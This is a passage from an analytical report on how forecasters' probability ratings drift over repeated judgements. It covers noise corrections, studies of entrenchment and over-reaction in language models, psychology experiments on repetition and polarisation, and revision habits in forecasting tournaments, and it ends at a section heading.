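Here variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the belief variance is 0.04, so that forecasters' settled views typically lie about 20 points from the average, and the noise variance is 0.0025, so that their answers typically miss those views by 5 points. A coherent panel has a true slope of zero, but its measured slope is −0.0025/0.0425, or about −0.059. An entrenched panel with a true slope of +0.05 has a measured slope of (0.002 − 0.0025)/0.0425, or about −0.012, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that its forecasters slightly over-react.

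Noise also inflates movement, because each revision contains the errors of two ratings and so adds twice the noise variance, or 0.005 here. Augenblick and Rabin considered the problem minor at ordinary levels of noise. In their simulation of 20 fairly informative signals, errors of about this size raised the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction by only 8%. But the simulated forecaster quickly became almost certain, and they assumed that errors shrink near 0% and 100%. Someone who rates an AI timeline for 36 quarters may stay near 60% throughout. Her 35 revisions would then contain about 0.175 of spurious movement, compared with 0.24 of legitimate movement over the whole life of the question.

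Augenblick and Rabin add that very large fluctuations may deserve to count as irrational if the person's beliefs change and not just her reports. That is a fair point about rationality in general, but a researcher looking for drift still has to remove these fluctuations, because random changes don't move judgements consistently toward one stance.

Random error distorts Nordhaus's test in the same way. Successive revisions share the middle rating, so an error in that rating raises one revision and lowers the other. If news and random error both have a typical size of 5 points, a coherent forecaster's revisions will have a correlation of about −0.33. Random error can't explain why 50 of the 51 results were positive, since it would have made the correlations more negative.

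A return to stance is the easiest pattern to mistake for noise. With a separate measurement of the stance, a researcher can estimate

revision = a + R × (stance − previous rating) + error

The slope R is the share of the gap to her stance that a forecaster closes from one rating to the next. The sceptic with a stance of 10% slid from 60% to 45%, so she closed 15/50, or 30%, of the gap. But if her previous rating was too high by chance, the gap looks too wide, and the fall that follows looks like a return to her stance. Suppose the true gaps in a panel have a variance of 0.01 and the noise variance is again 0.0025. Perfectly rational people would then have a measured slope of 0.0025/(0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.2, so they would appear to close 20% of the gap each time. The bias is larger than in the first regression because gaps vary less than ratings do.

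The table shows the usual sign of each result. The rows for over-reaction and noise are identical.

| Pattern | Slope on previous rating | Movement minus fall in uncertainty | Correlation of successive revisions | Slope on gap to stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | + | − | + | varies |
| Return to stance | varies | varies | − | + |
| Under-reaction | + | − | + | − |
| Over-reaction | − | + | − | + |
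| Noise | − | + | − | + |

### Removing the noise

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using an earlier rating as an *instrument*, a stand-in that varies with the quantity of interest but doesn't share its errors. Suppose a panel answers in January, April and July, and a researcher wants to know whether the April ratings predict the revisions from April to July. The error in each April rating affects both. The January ratings predict the April ratings well, but their errors have no connection with the errors in April or July. The corrected slope is

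covariance of January rating and April–July revision / covariance of January rating and April rating

Covariance is the average product of two quantities' differences from their means. If the January and April ratings have a covariance of 0.038 and the true slope is 0.05, the covariance in the numerator is 0.0019, and the ratio is 0.05 however much noise there is.

To check the method, Akke and colleagues simulated 300 runs of a perfectly rational agent and added noise to its ratings. The ordinary regression gave a slope of −0.035, which would wrongly indicate over-reaction. The corrected slope was 0.002, with a 95% interval that included zero. They also corrected the movement test by estimating the noise from successive revisions and subtracting it, which reduced the excess from 0.024 to about −0.001.

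The correction needs at least three ratings, and it fails if errors carry over from one rating to the next. For example, a panellist may remember a careless answer from January and repeat it in April, so both ratings contain the same error. To estimate return to stance, a researcher can use the January gap as the instrument for the April gap, but any error in the measured stance will affect both gaps, so it would help to measure the stance twice.

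Another remedy is to ask for the rating twice on the same occasion, with other questions in between. The researcher calculates the revision from the first answer and uses the second as the predictor, so the same error no longer appears on both sides. In the worked example, the covariance between the second answer and the revision is 0.002. Dividing this by the covariance between the two answers, 0.04, gives the true slope of 0.05. The researcher can also use the two answers to estimate the noise, because the variance of their difference is twice the noise variance. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, but with a language model the researcher can ask the question in two separate conversations, so that the first answer can't influence the second.

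### Entrenchment in older language models

He and colleagues tested six language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released much more capable systems, so the results are best read as a record of earlier models.

The models answered three types of question. The first were forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, about events whose outcomes became known after the models' training data ended. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. For the third, the models decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and the reviewers' comments.

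In half of the experiments, the model wrote out its reasoning step by step (*chain of thought*) without receiving new evidence. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, then read the reasoning and gave the probability of the claim after each step. In the other half, the model debated a copy of itself that took the opposite side. He and colleagues also varied the standing instructions, giving the model either none, a "critical thinking" prompt to consider that it might be wrong, or a "prior-conforming" prompt to argue only for its existing belief.

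The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups with chain of thought (six models, three prompts and three types of question), and 48 of those positive slopes were statistically significant. The three negative slopes all came from paper reviews under the prompt to stick to the existing belief, where one would least expect them. Each cell below averages the published scores from 18 set-ups.

| Type of question | Average slope, chain of thought | Positive slopes | Average slope, debate | Positive slopes |
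|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 18 | −0.01 | 6 |
| Opinions | 0.10 | 18 | 0.07 | 17 |
| Paper reviews | 0.06 | 15 | 0.14 | 18 |

The paper gives a higher average of 0.086 for chain-of-thought paper reviews, apparently because it ignores the minus signs.

For forecasting, the average slope with chain of thought was 0.037. Each slope describes a single step of reasoning, so even a small one can add up over several steps. If the average revision is zero at 50%, a rating of 80% would rise by 1.1 points in one step and reach about 93% after ten steps with the same slope, without the model having learned anything.

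The critical-thinking prompt had little effect. Across all types of question, He and colleagues report an average slope of 0.075 without instructions and 0.072 with the prompt, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. In forecasting with chain of thought, the average fell from 0.031 to 0.018, but nearly all of the drop came from Gemini, whose slope fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The average for the other five models hardly changed, and three of them had slightly higher slopes with the prompt. The prior-conforming prompt had a larger effect on forecasting, making the models more entrenched and doubling the average to 0.062.

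Debate gave mixed results. From a regression over all their data, He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. In forecasting, two-thirds of the slopes were slightly negative and none was statistically significant, which supports that conclusion. In paper reviews, however, debate more than doubled the average slope. Debate is reasonable to try for forecasts, but it isn't safe to assume that arguing both sides helps in general.

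### Do positive slopes show bias?

Independent noise can't have created these positive slopes, because it biases the slope downward. If belief and noise variances were the same as in the worked example, the measured forecasting average of 0.037 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.10. He and colleagues did not correct for noise, so they may have understated the entrenchment.

Errors that aren't independent are a more serious concern. The judge received the whole chain of reasoning at once and gave a probability for every step in a single reply. It was told to base each probability on the steps up to that point, but it had already read the conclusion. If the conclusion influences its early scores even slightly, the slope will be positive even with no entrenchment. Suppose the true ratings before and after a step differ by about 10 points, in a direction that the earlier rating doesn't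 predict, and the earlier score already includes a tenth of this change. With a belief variance of 0.04, the measured slope would be about 0.02, more than half of the forecasting average.

He and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o, against other models and two people. Their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88, so the scores are unlikely to be peculiar to one model. But the two people did the task in exactly the same way as GPT-4o, so hindsight may have affected their scores too. Scoring each step in a separate conversation, with the later steps hidden, would be a better check.

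A positive slope could also mean that the models began too cautiously. If a model's first answer is 60% when its knowledge supports 80%, and it then moves to 80%, it violates the martingale property but improves its forecast. However, He and colleagues compared slopes with Brier scores across set-ups, each with more than 100 questions, and found that forecasts were worse where the slope was further from zero. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. With chain of thought, the score was slightly better than this when the slope was zero, and worse when the slope was 0.04. The relationship remained after they allowed for differences between models, prompts, question types and reasoning methods.

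This is evidence against the harmless-caution explanation, at least for these models. But they did little better than guessing on these forecasting questions, and greater confidence worsens a guesser's expected score. If a claim's true probability is 50%, moving from 60% to 70% raises the expected Brier score from 0.26 to 0.29. A model with more knowledge might improve its score by making the same move. He et al. also found that reasoning had a slight overall tendency to bring ratings closer to the truth, and they acknowledge that they did not show a link between slopes and accuracy for paper reviews.

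### Over-reaction in newer models

Akke and colleagues found the opposite when they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. These models are at least a generation newer than the ones He and colleagues used, though they aren't the latest either.

The models had to plan laboratory experiments. In one task, a model looked for the combination of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature that made a chemical reaction work best. In each of ten rounds, it proposed a small batch of experiments and received the results from an existing dataset. After each round, GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability that the model gave to each option, such as a particular solvent, being part of the best combination. Akke and colleagues also inferred probabilities from the experiments the model chose.

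After correction for noise, ratings still moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and the slope on the previous rating was negative in every round. Both ways of estimating the probabilities showed this. The first laboratory results moved ratings about three times as much as later ones, as if they had overridden most of the model's prior.

Prior knowledge made little difference to the models' over-reaction, which appeared in all three versions of the task. In one version the models saw the real chemical names, and in another they saw generic labels, usually with chemical properties. In the third, Akke and colleagues disguised the options as unrelated things such as cars and trees, so that knowledge of chemistry was useless.

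The correction removes only errors that don't persist from one round to the next. If GPT-5-mini overrates an option for a few rounds and then stops, some false over-reaction will remain. Its estimates were also overconfident when Akke and colleagues compared them with the full datasets, and they could not tell whether the overconfidence came from GPT-5-mini or from the models it was judging. The agreement with the models' actual choices is reassuring, but those choices often appeared in the reasoning GPT-5-mini read.

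The two studies don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ in what happens between ratings. In chain of thought, the model has no new data to over-react to and responds only to its own text. In the laboratory tasks, new results arrive every round, each batch covers a tiny part of the possible combinations, and the prompt contains the full list of past results. The same model might give too much weight to new results and also strengthen its existing opinion when it has only its own text to respond to. But the studies used different models, which could also explain some of the difference. Running the newer models on He and colleagues' questions would help to separate these explanations.

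Akke and colleagues describe the earlier finding as beliefs drifting back toward the prior, which would be a return to stance in this report's terms. A positive Martingale Score instead means that ratings moved further in the direction they already leaned. Neither study measured a stance separately before the ratings began, so neither tested for a return to one.

A language model that rates an AI timeline every quarter would face both situations, because it would read fresh news and then reason at length about a question on which its training data contain strong opinions. Neither set of experiments shows which tendency would be stronger.

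### Training a model to agree with itself

*From Drift to Coherence* avoids the need for a judge by using multiple-choice questions and reading the exact probability of each answer directly from the model. It tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each model answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view.

The probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Two methods reduced this drift, and they worked best together. The first was to ask the question several times in separate conversations and put those "seed" answers into the prompt at the start. The second was *fine-tuning* (further training of an existing model), which rewarded the model when its early probabilities matched the ones it would give several answers later. The fine-tuning used questions from only one of the three test collections, CommonsenseQA, but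 it also reduced drift on the other two.

Repeated answering without seed answers lowered accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, Llama chose the right answer 78% of the time when asked normally and 50% of the time under this procedure. With five seed answers, its accuracy returned to 78%.

The effect on calibration was less consistent. The table gives Llama's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

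| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 0.123 | 0.194 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

Fine-tuning with five seeds improved on the ordinary answer in all three collections, but fine-tuning with one seed made calibration worse in two. The worse results are less surprising given that the training rewarded the model for matching its own later probabilities, without using the correct answers. A model that ends at 90% for a wrong answer can match that target perfectly by giving 90% from the start.

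The experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether training reduces drift, but it measures only how far the probabilities move as the answers accumulate, not whether they move toward the model's initial leaning or away from it. The fine-tuning made the models more stable, but it might have done so by removing entrenchment (movement toward the initial leaning), movement away from it, or some of both.

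## Experiments in which people judge the same claim again

When people judge a claim again, they bring their earlier answers and thoughts with them, unlike a language model in a fresh conversation. Experiments on people can therefore show how repetition affects a judgement, with or without new evidence in between.

Most of the experiments without new evidence measured attitudes, meaning how strongly someone is for or against something. A stronger attitude isn't necessarily a mistake, because if you like a policy more after thinking about it for ten minutes, you may have found out what you think. But if your probability for a claim rises after ten minutes of thought, and you could have predicted the rise, you have violated the martingale property. The attitude experiments can therefore show that repetition makes judgements more extreme, but not that it makes probabilities wrong.

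### Thinking without learning anything

People's attitudes toward something become more extreme when they think about it than when they are distracted. Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and number of cognitions as determinants of attitude change*, suspected that thought produces additional ideas that agree with the first impression, so that someone who likes a man described as honest might go on to imagine that he is also generous. They tested this by having 64 people rate fictitious persons described with either four or eight adjectives.

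An earlier experiment by Sadler and Tesser supports this explanation. People who thought about a likeable partner listed more positive thoughts than people the experimenters distracted, and people who thought about a dislikeable partner listed more negative ones. The thinking and distracted groups listed similar numbers of thoughts that went against their initial attitude.

A forecaster could make the same mistake. If the optimist spends an evening thinking about AI progress, she may come up with five reasons to expect it soon and one to doubt it. All six come from things she already knew, but the imbalance may feel like new evidence.

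The effect may be small, though. In a later test on topics including alcohol and food, Min (2005, *Message-induced polarization and depolarization*) found that just thinking about a topic made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing the reasons for an attitude made it slightly less extreme. The second result is mildly encouraging for the remedy of writing down contrary reasons.

### Stating the same attitude repeatedly

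Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, tested whether stating an attitude repeatedly is enough to make it more extreme. They gave 150 students a questionnaire about political issues such as nuclear power and capital punishment. Each issue came up zero, one, three or five times. Half of the students answered on a nine-point scale, and the other half chose between two adjectives, such as "harmful" and "beneficial". Everyone then rated the issues on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support".

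The students who had chosen between adjectives gave final ratings further from the midpoint on issues they had judged more often. The students who had used the nine-point scale showed no such trend. Downing and colleagues think these students roughly remembered the number they had given and stayed near it. The difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the experiment is only weak evidence that the format matters.

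Choosing between two adjectives also forces people with no opinion to take a side, and they may stick to it afterwards. Downing and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 61 students spoke about issues in their own words and knew they could be neutral. The students' average distance from the midpoint, out of a possible 14, was 8.0 for issues they hadn't spoken about, 7.8 after one spoken answer, 8.2 after three and 9.1 after five. On a probability scale, the difference between no answers and five would be about four percentage points, such as a rise from 78% to 82%.

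The spoken answers also seemed to become more extreme and less elaborate, though these trends were not quite significant. A student might begin with "I'm mostly in favour, but the cost worries me" and end with "in favour". The judges who scored the recordings sometimes heard remarks such as "As I already said", so they could tell that the student was repeating an answer.

Other researchers had tested for the effect and not found it. Powell and Fazio reported in 1984 that repetition made people answer faster but not more extremely. Downing and colleagues reply that this was a weak test because it compared different people's ratings of the same issues instead of each person's ratings across issues. Powell and Fazio had also used only numbered scales. A later experiment by Fazio and others used two-way choices and again found no consistent effect, but it had only 18 participants.

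Fazio also argued that repetition affects only people who start out neutral. Norris (2011) is unconvinced in *Real or Artifact?*, partly because the effect appeared when students were free to stay neutral. Neutral people also have the most room to move. Someone who answers 8 on a nine-point scale can go up by only one point, and a forecaster at 95% can go up by only five percentage points. A real effect would therefore be hard to detect in people with strong views.

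Norris reviews two further experiments that bear on forecasting panels. In one, repeatedly stating an attitude on a subject such as a nuclear test ban also made people's attitudes on related subjects more extreme. If this applies to probabilities, a forecaster who rates one claim about AI every quarter might shift her ratings of other claims too. In the other, Brauer et al. (1995) controlled how often people stated their views during a group discussion, and those who repeated a view ended up holding it more extremely. Repetition may therefore account for some of the polarisation in groups, which psychologists had usually explained by the new arguments people hear or by their wish to outdo like-minded peers.

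### Does the judgement change, or only the answer?

An attitude has no correct value, so it is hard to say whether a more extreme one is an exaggeration. Downing and colleagues avoided this problem by testing memory for colour. They showed 55 students Chinese characters in shades from red through purple to blue, and the students described the colour each time. Later, the students saw the same characters in black and recalled their colours on a nine-point scale. They gave more extreme answers for characters they had seen more often.

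Norris repeated the experiment with 611 students, who clicked "red" or "blue" each time a character appeared, and also asked how confident they were in the colours they recalled:

| Times judged | Average distance from midpoint (0 to 4) | Average confidence (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.37 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 2.46 | 6.20 |
| 8 | 2.54 | 6.45 |

Repetition seems to have increased the students' exaggeration. Better memory could justify some answers further from the midpoint, because each repetition showed the colour again and gave the students more evidence about the characters they judged more often. But the nine shades were evenly spaced and appeared equally often, so if each shade corresponds to one point on the scale, perfect answers would average 2.22 points from the midpoint. The students' answers averaged more than that after three judgements and more still after eight.

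The way people use a scale may explain part of the exaggeration. A student who remembers a bluish purple but feels very sure that it was more blue than red may choose the bluest number. Norris tested this in a second experiment by replacing the numbers with samples of the shades. Repetition still raised confidence, but it no longer made the answers more extreme. Norris concluded that both the use of the scale and a change in the judgement itself contribute to the effect. The role of confidence is less certain, because nobody varied confidence independently of repetition.

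Unlike a colour scale, a probability scale asks people how sure they are. If repetition makes a forecaster more confident without giving her any evidence, that confidence can directly affect her rating. But a probability is also a number she can remember, and the students who had used numbers from the start showed no trend. Experiments on attitudes and colours can't show which of these considerations matters more for probabilities.

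### Asking for the same number twice

When people judge the probability of the same event twice without new information, their answers vary substantially. Tee, Sundh and Chater, in *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases*, attribute this to people basing each judgement on a few occasions they recall or imagine. On this view, a person asked for the chance of rain counts how many of those occasions were wet, and the answer changes because different occasions come to mind the next time.

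Small samples can produce a lot of variation. A person might be able to recall many occasions, 60% of which favour a claim. If she recalls ten of them at random, the share that favour the claim will typically differ from 60% by about 15 points. The optimist's rise from 60% to 70% could come from recalling one more favourable occasion out of ten.

People's probability judgements also tend to avoid extremes. Tee and colleagues suggest that people may miscount what they recall, or may move their answers toward the middle to allow for a small sample. For example, someone who recalls nine favourable cases out of ten might act as if she had seen one more of each kind, and answer 10/12, or 83%. Tee and colleagues tested whether this adjustment adapts when most events are unlikely or most are likely. The adjustment stayed roughly symmetric, so it pulled answers toward 50% rather than toward the typical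 probability in the experiment.

This pull biases the person's answers but does not make them drift further over time. She starts with a fresh sample each time and adjusts it in the same way, so her answers scatter around the same value. They would drift only if she started from her last answer and adjusted it again, or if what she remembered increasingly favoured one side.

Vul and Pashler (2008) asked 428 people to estimate quantities, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then asked them without warning to guess again. Some people made their second guess immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and averaging helped more after three weeks. This suggests that people had partly forgotten their first guess by then, so their second was more independent of it.

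Averaging the two guesses helps because some of their errors differ and partly cancel, but it does not reduce an error that both guesses share. If the optimist always discounts bad news, averaging her January and April ratings will reduce the noise but not the discounting.

### Repetition that favours "true"

Repetition can also make people believe a statement more, whatever view they began with. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino showed this in 1977 by asking students to rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Students rated the statements that appeared every time as more likely to be true on later occasions, whether or not they were true, while their ratings of new statements stayed about the same. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*, and a common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in and people mistake this ease for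 a sign of truth.

The illusory truth effect and entrenchment would both raise the optimist's rating of "advanced AI will arrive by 2035". Illusory truth would also raise the rating of the sceptic at 10%, while entrenchment would lower it. A panel could also separate the two effects by giving half of its members the opposite claim, "advanced AI will not arrive by 2035". If familiarity is responsible, repeating that claim should make those members think arrival less likely, even if they are optimists.

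### When the new evidence is mixed

In 1967, Pitz, Downing and Reinhold studied people who revised a probability as they received evidence one piece at a time. The participants raised their ratings when evidence supported the hypothesis they currently favoured, but often failed to lower them enough when evidence went against it. The researchers called this *inertia*.

Suppose each piece of evidence is 1.5 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Two pieces in favour should move a person from 50% to 60% and then 69%, and two pieces against should bring her back to 60% and then 50%. If she gives contrary evidence only half its proper weight (on the log-odds scale), her last two ratings will be 65% and 60% instead. She ends ten points too high, even though the evidence was balanced.

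Experiments like this are closer to forecasting than the attitude experiments are, because people state probabilities and the researcher can calculate what the evidence justifies. But the participants started with no view about the hypotheses and became attached to whichever one the early evidence favoured. These experiments therefore show people becoming entrenched in a recent leaning, not a long-standing view.

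Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students with long-standing views on capital punishment, half of them supporters and half opponents. They gave everyone two studies, one suggesting that capital punishment deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side thought the study that supported its own view was more convincing and found more fault with the other study. Both sides also reported that their attitudes had become more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence.

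This could happen with probabilities. Suppose one study doubles the odds of a claim and another halves them. Someone at 60% who dislikes the second study and gives it half weight rises to 68%, while someone at 40% who dislikes the first and gives it half weight falls to 32%. Readers who gave both studies full weight would not move.

But researchers in that experiment relied on students' own reports of how much their attitudes had changed, instead of comparing ratings from before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) examined this in four studies in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*. People again judged essays on two controversial issues in a biased way, and those who were more biased reported more change. However, critics of the original experiment have found polarisation less often when they measured change directly.

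For a series of ratings, the measure that matters is the direct one, which compares a person's earlier and later ratings. If she is asked how her attitude changed, she has to remember the old one, and she may assume it moved because she has just read something she found convincing. A panel that has her earlier rating on file doesn't need to ask. People may also judge evidence unfairly without changing their ratings much. An opponent of capital punishment who reads two studies, dismisses one as flawed and finds in the other only what she already believed has little reason to change her rating.

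### Too much weight on weak evidence

How much weight people give to evidence also depends on its strength. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two possibilities was true. Before each signal, the two were equally likely. When the signal justified a rating below 60%, people's ratings were too high. They were about right between 60% and 67%, and too low above that. People treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong.

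On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to these answers, people give a rating of about 56.5% when the evidence justifies 55%, and about 83% when it justifies 90%. Taken literally, the curve implies that the same evidence has more effect when it comes in small pieces. For example, ten independent news items, each 1.1 times as likely if a claim is true, justify a rise from 50% to 72%. Someone who follows the curve would reach 81% after the ten items, but only 70% if all of that evidence came in a single item. The real gap is probably smaller, because people in the experiment also gave too little weight to the number of signals they received.

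Over-reaction of this kind doesn't produce drift on its own, but it can make drift worse when someone also weighs the two sides unequally. If ten items favour a claim and ten equally weak ones count against it, someone who exaggerates all twenty will swing up and down but end where she began. Now suppose she starts at 60% and gives the contrary items half weight. She would end at 71% without over-reaction, and at 76% if she exaggerated every item as the curve predicts before halving the contrary ones.

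Market prices followed a similar pattern. Augenblick and colleagues studied betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and trading in options on the S&P 500 share index. They found that prices generally moved too much when the outcome was far off and the news was weak, and tended to move too little closer to the outcome. A claim about 2035 is far from settled, so people might over-react to much of the news about it. But prices reflect traders' willingness to take risks as well as their beliefs, so this is less direct evidence about individual forecasters.

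Experience during the experiment reduced people's errors for both weak and strong signals. This suggests that training might help, but a much longer experiment gives reason for caution.

### Biases that survive 10,000 judgements

Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021), in *Individual differences in the perception of probability*, analysed the estimates of 11 people who each watched 10,000 draws of red and green rings from a virtual box. They had to keep estimating the probability that the next ring would be green, and earned money for accuracy. The proportion of green rings occasionally changed without warning.

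The group's typical estimates were close to the true probabilities, but most individuals were biased. Of the 11 participants, five stayed too close to 50% and five went too far from it. When the evidence justified 80%, the most cautious person's pattern implied an estimate of about 64%, and the most extreme person's implied about 93%. These figures leave out a smaller tendency of most participants to answer too high. The opposite biases largely cancelled in the group, but Khaw and colleagues warn that this might not happen with another 11 people, so a panel can't rely on it.

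These biases lasted through all ten sessions of 1,000 draws, even with money at stake. People who gave relatively extreme estimates in the first half of the experiment tended to do so in the second half too (a correlation of 0.59). But the participants never saw the true probability directly, so the experiment doesn't show how clear feedback on their calibration would have affected the biases.

Their ratings were also noisy. Even the most consistent person would typically miss by about ten points when her usual estimate was 60%. The participants also left their estimates unchanged after more than 90% of draws. Khaw and colleagues therefore looked separately at the times when people did change their estimates, and found that the group as a whole changed them slightly too much.

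None of this is drift toward a prior stance, because nobody has a long-held opinion about rings in a virtual box. A person who always exaggerates will answer 93% when the evidence justifies 80%, both on her first rating and on her thousandth. She would look overconfident about an AI timeline from the start, but wouldn't become more so each quarter.

### What would happen if the earlier rating were hidden

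Several mechanisms could make people drift, and they need different remedies. In *selective recall*, people remember evidence for their view more easily than evidence against it. In *selective search*, they look for supporting evidence. A wish for *consistency* keeps them close to the number they gave last time. *Commitment* makes them defend the side they have taken, particularly in public, even if they have forgotten the number.

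Someone who judges a claim again may also treat her earlier verdict as evidence. Norris illustrates this with a model by Judd and Brauer, using made-up numbers for a person evaluating Timex watches. She considers them cheap and fashionable but dislikes their short battery life, and her points for and against add up to 1.10. The second time, she includes her earlier favourable verdict as a further point, which brings the total to 1.26. After many evaluations, she relies heavily on that verdict and no longer counts the battery, and the total is 2.65, even though the watches have not changed.

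A forecaster would do the equivalent if she treated part of her last rating as new evidence. If she adds a fifth of her current log-odds each time, a rating of 60% becomes 62%, 64%, 67% and then 70% without any new evidence. The optimist's four answers follow a similar pattern.

A researcher could separate some of these mechanisms by leaving enough time between rounds for people to forget their earlier ratings, then showing those ratings to half of the panel and hiding them from the other half.

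| Mechanism | Expected effect of hiding the earlier rating | What else should reduce the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Selective recall | Little or none | A full record of the evidence to read before answering |
| Selective search | Little or none | The same reading material for everyone |
| Consistency | Ratings move more, toward the evidence or toward the stance | Nothing else needed if she has forgotten the number |
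| Commitment | Little if she remembers her side | Private ratings |
| Earlier verdict used as evidence | Less drift if she has forgotten the verdict | Instructions to start again from the evidence |

Hiding the rating could therefore make drift worse. If a wish to be consistent has kept the optimist at 60% while selective recall pushes her upward, she may move further once she can't see her old rating. This may have happened to the students in Downing and colleagues' study, where those who could remember a number did not shift and those who had chosen only a side became more extreme. The same wish would also keep her at 60% when good evidence justified 40%, so a panel that displays old ratings may get steadier ratings that are no better.

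If hiding the rating makes no difference, selective recall and selective search are the likelier causes, though two opposite effects could also cancel out. The researcher could then give everyone the same articles, which should mostly stop drift from selective search. People who remember the articles selectively would still drift unless they could reread them before answering.

### Entrenchment or return to stance

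The experiments support entrenchment better than a return to stance. People move further in the direction they already lean after thinking about a subject or stating a view several times, and they resist evidence against a hypothesis they have come to favour. The evidence for this resistance, called inertia, is the most relevant because it concerns probabilities. The effect of repetition without new evidence on probabilities is less certain, because the studies in which people became more extreme measured attitudes or remembered colours.

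Ratings in a quarterly panel are also much further apart, at three months, whereas Downing and colleagues' students answered again within a single session. The researchers suspected that the effect would fade. Entrenchment could still build up between ratings if people keep thinking and talking about AI, but those experiments didn't test this.

To test whether people's ratings drift back toward their original views, a researcher would have to measure those views, give people evidence strong enough to move their ratings well away from them, and ask again weeks later, when nothing relevant had happened in between. Lord, Ross and Lepper knew their students' views in advance, but gave them mixed evidence and looked for immediate change. Selective recall makes a drift back plausible, but these experiments don't show how often it happens.

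## How forecasters revise in tournaments

Most of these experiments lasted between an hour and a few weeks and used evidence that the researcher chose. Forecasting tournaments follow people for months while real news arrives, and the questions eventually resolve. The largest record comes from the geopolitical tournament that Merkle and Hartman analysed. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities to the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the tournament. They could revise a probability on any day, and they knew the organisers would rank them by Brier score. But nobody measured their stances on the questions beforehand.

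### Small, frequent revisions

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) used over 400,000 of these forecasts, on almost 500 questions, to test whether people's skill can be judged from how they revise. Their main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. They measured how often each person revised, how large the revisions were, and how often the person re-entered the same forecast. For example, someone who enters 25%, 25%, 45% and 9% has made three distinct forecasts. The two revisions average 28 percentage points, and one of the four entries is a restatement.

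The average forecaster gave only two distinct probabilities per question, 20 points apart. About 19% of entries restated the forecaster's previous probability. Half of the questions were open for less than 81 days.

Atanasov and colleagues measured each forecaster's habits on a random half of their questions and accuracy on the other half, so luck on a particular question couldn't affect both. The table shows the Brier scores their model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is low or high on one habit and average on the others. It uses the doubled scale, on which always answering 50% scores 0.50.

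| Habit | Low | Score if low | High | Score if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct ratings per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries that restate | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Small revisions and frequent revisions seem to be associated with accuracy for different reasons. Forecasters who made small revisions had more accurate first ratings, so they had less to correct. Those who revised often started out no more accurate than others but had much more accurate final ratings.

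Telling forecasters to revise in smaller steps would be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final scores as if all their revisions had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the scores up to 4% worse, while revisions 20–30% larger improved them by only 0.3%. About 65% of people would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones, which suggests that forecasters under-reacted slightly overall.

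Some of this under-reaction may occur because forecasters don't account for the time left before a question's deadline. About 73% of the questions asked whether an event would happen by a certain date and had the outcome "no". On such questions, probability estimates should usually fall as the deadline approaches, even without news.

### What a restated rating can mean

Atanasov and colleagues expected restating a forecast to go with poor accuracy, because it looks like attachment to an old view, but they found only a weak relationship. The share of restatements had almost no correlation with Brier scores (0.04). A relationship appeared when they controlled for how often people revised, since frequent revisers also restate more, but it was no longer clear once they also controlled for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

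A forecaster who enters 25% again may have made a sound judgement. She may have read one encouraging article and one discouraging article of equal weight, or seen nothing that justified a change of a whole percentage point. She may also have been inattentive. People who frequently restated their forecasts logged in more, but they didn't click on more of the news links the site offered. Or she may have read strong evidence against her forecast and explained it away. That would be drift if her stance favoured the old number.

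Atanasov and colleagues estimated that restating a forecast reduced accuracy less on questions about events that had a deadline and didn't happen than on other questions, although neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Restating should do the most harm on the questions about events that didn't happen, because an unchanged forecast ignores the passing of time.

People who restated often were also less accurate in their first ratings. At least part of the link between frequent restating and lower accuracy therefore exists because less accurate people restate more often, not because restating makes them less accurate.

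A researcher could separate these explanations better by examining the forecaster's later revisions. The forecasters in this analysis couldn't see each other's ratings, so the others' revisions provide a rough, independent measure of the news. If the others moved from 25% to 15% while one person restated 25%, and she came down a month later, she was probably inattentive or resisting the evidence. If her later revisions were unrelated to the others' earlier changes, her restatement was more likely sound. To distinguish inattention from resistance, the researcher would also need to know what she had read.

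### Too much movement

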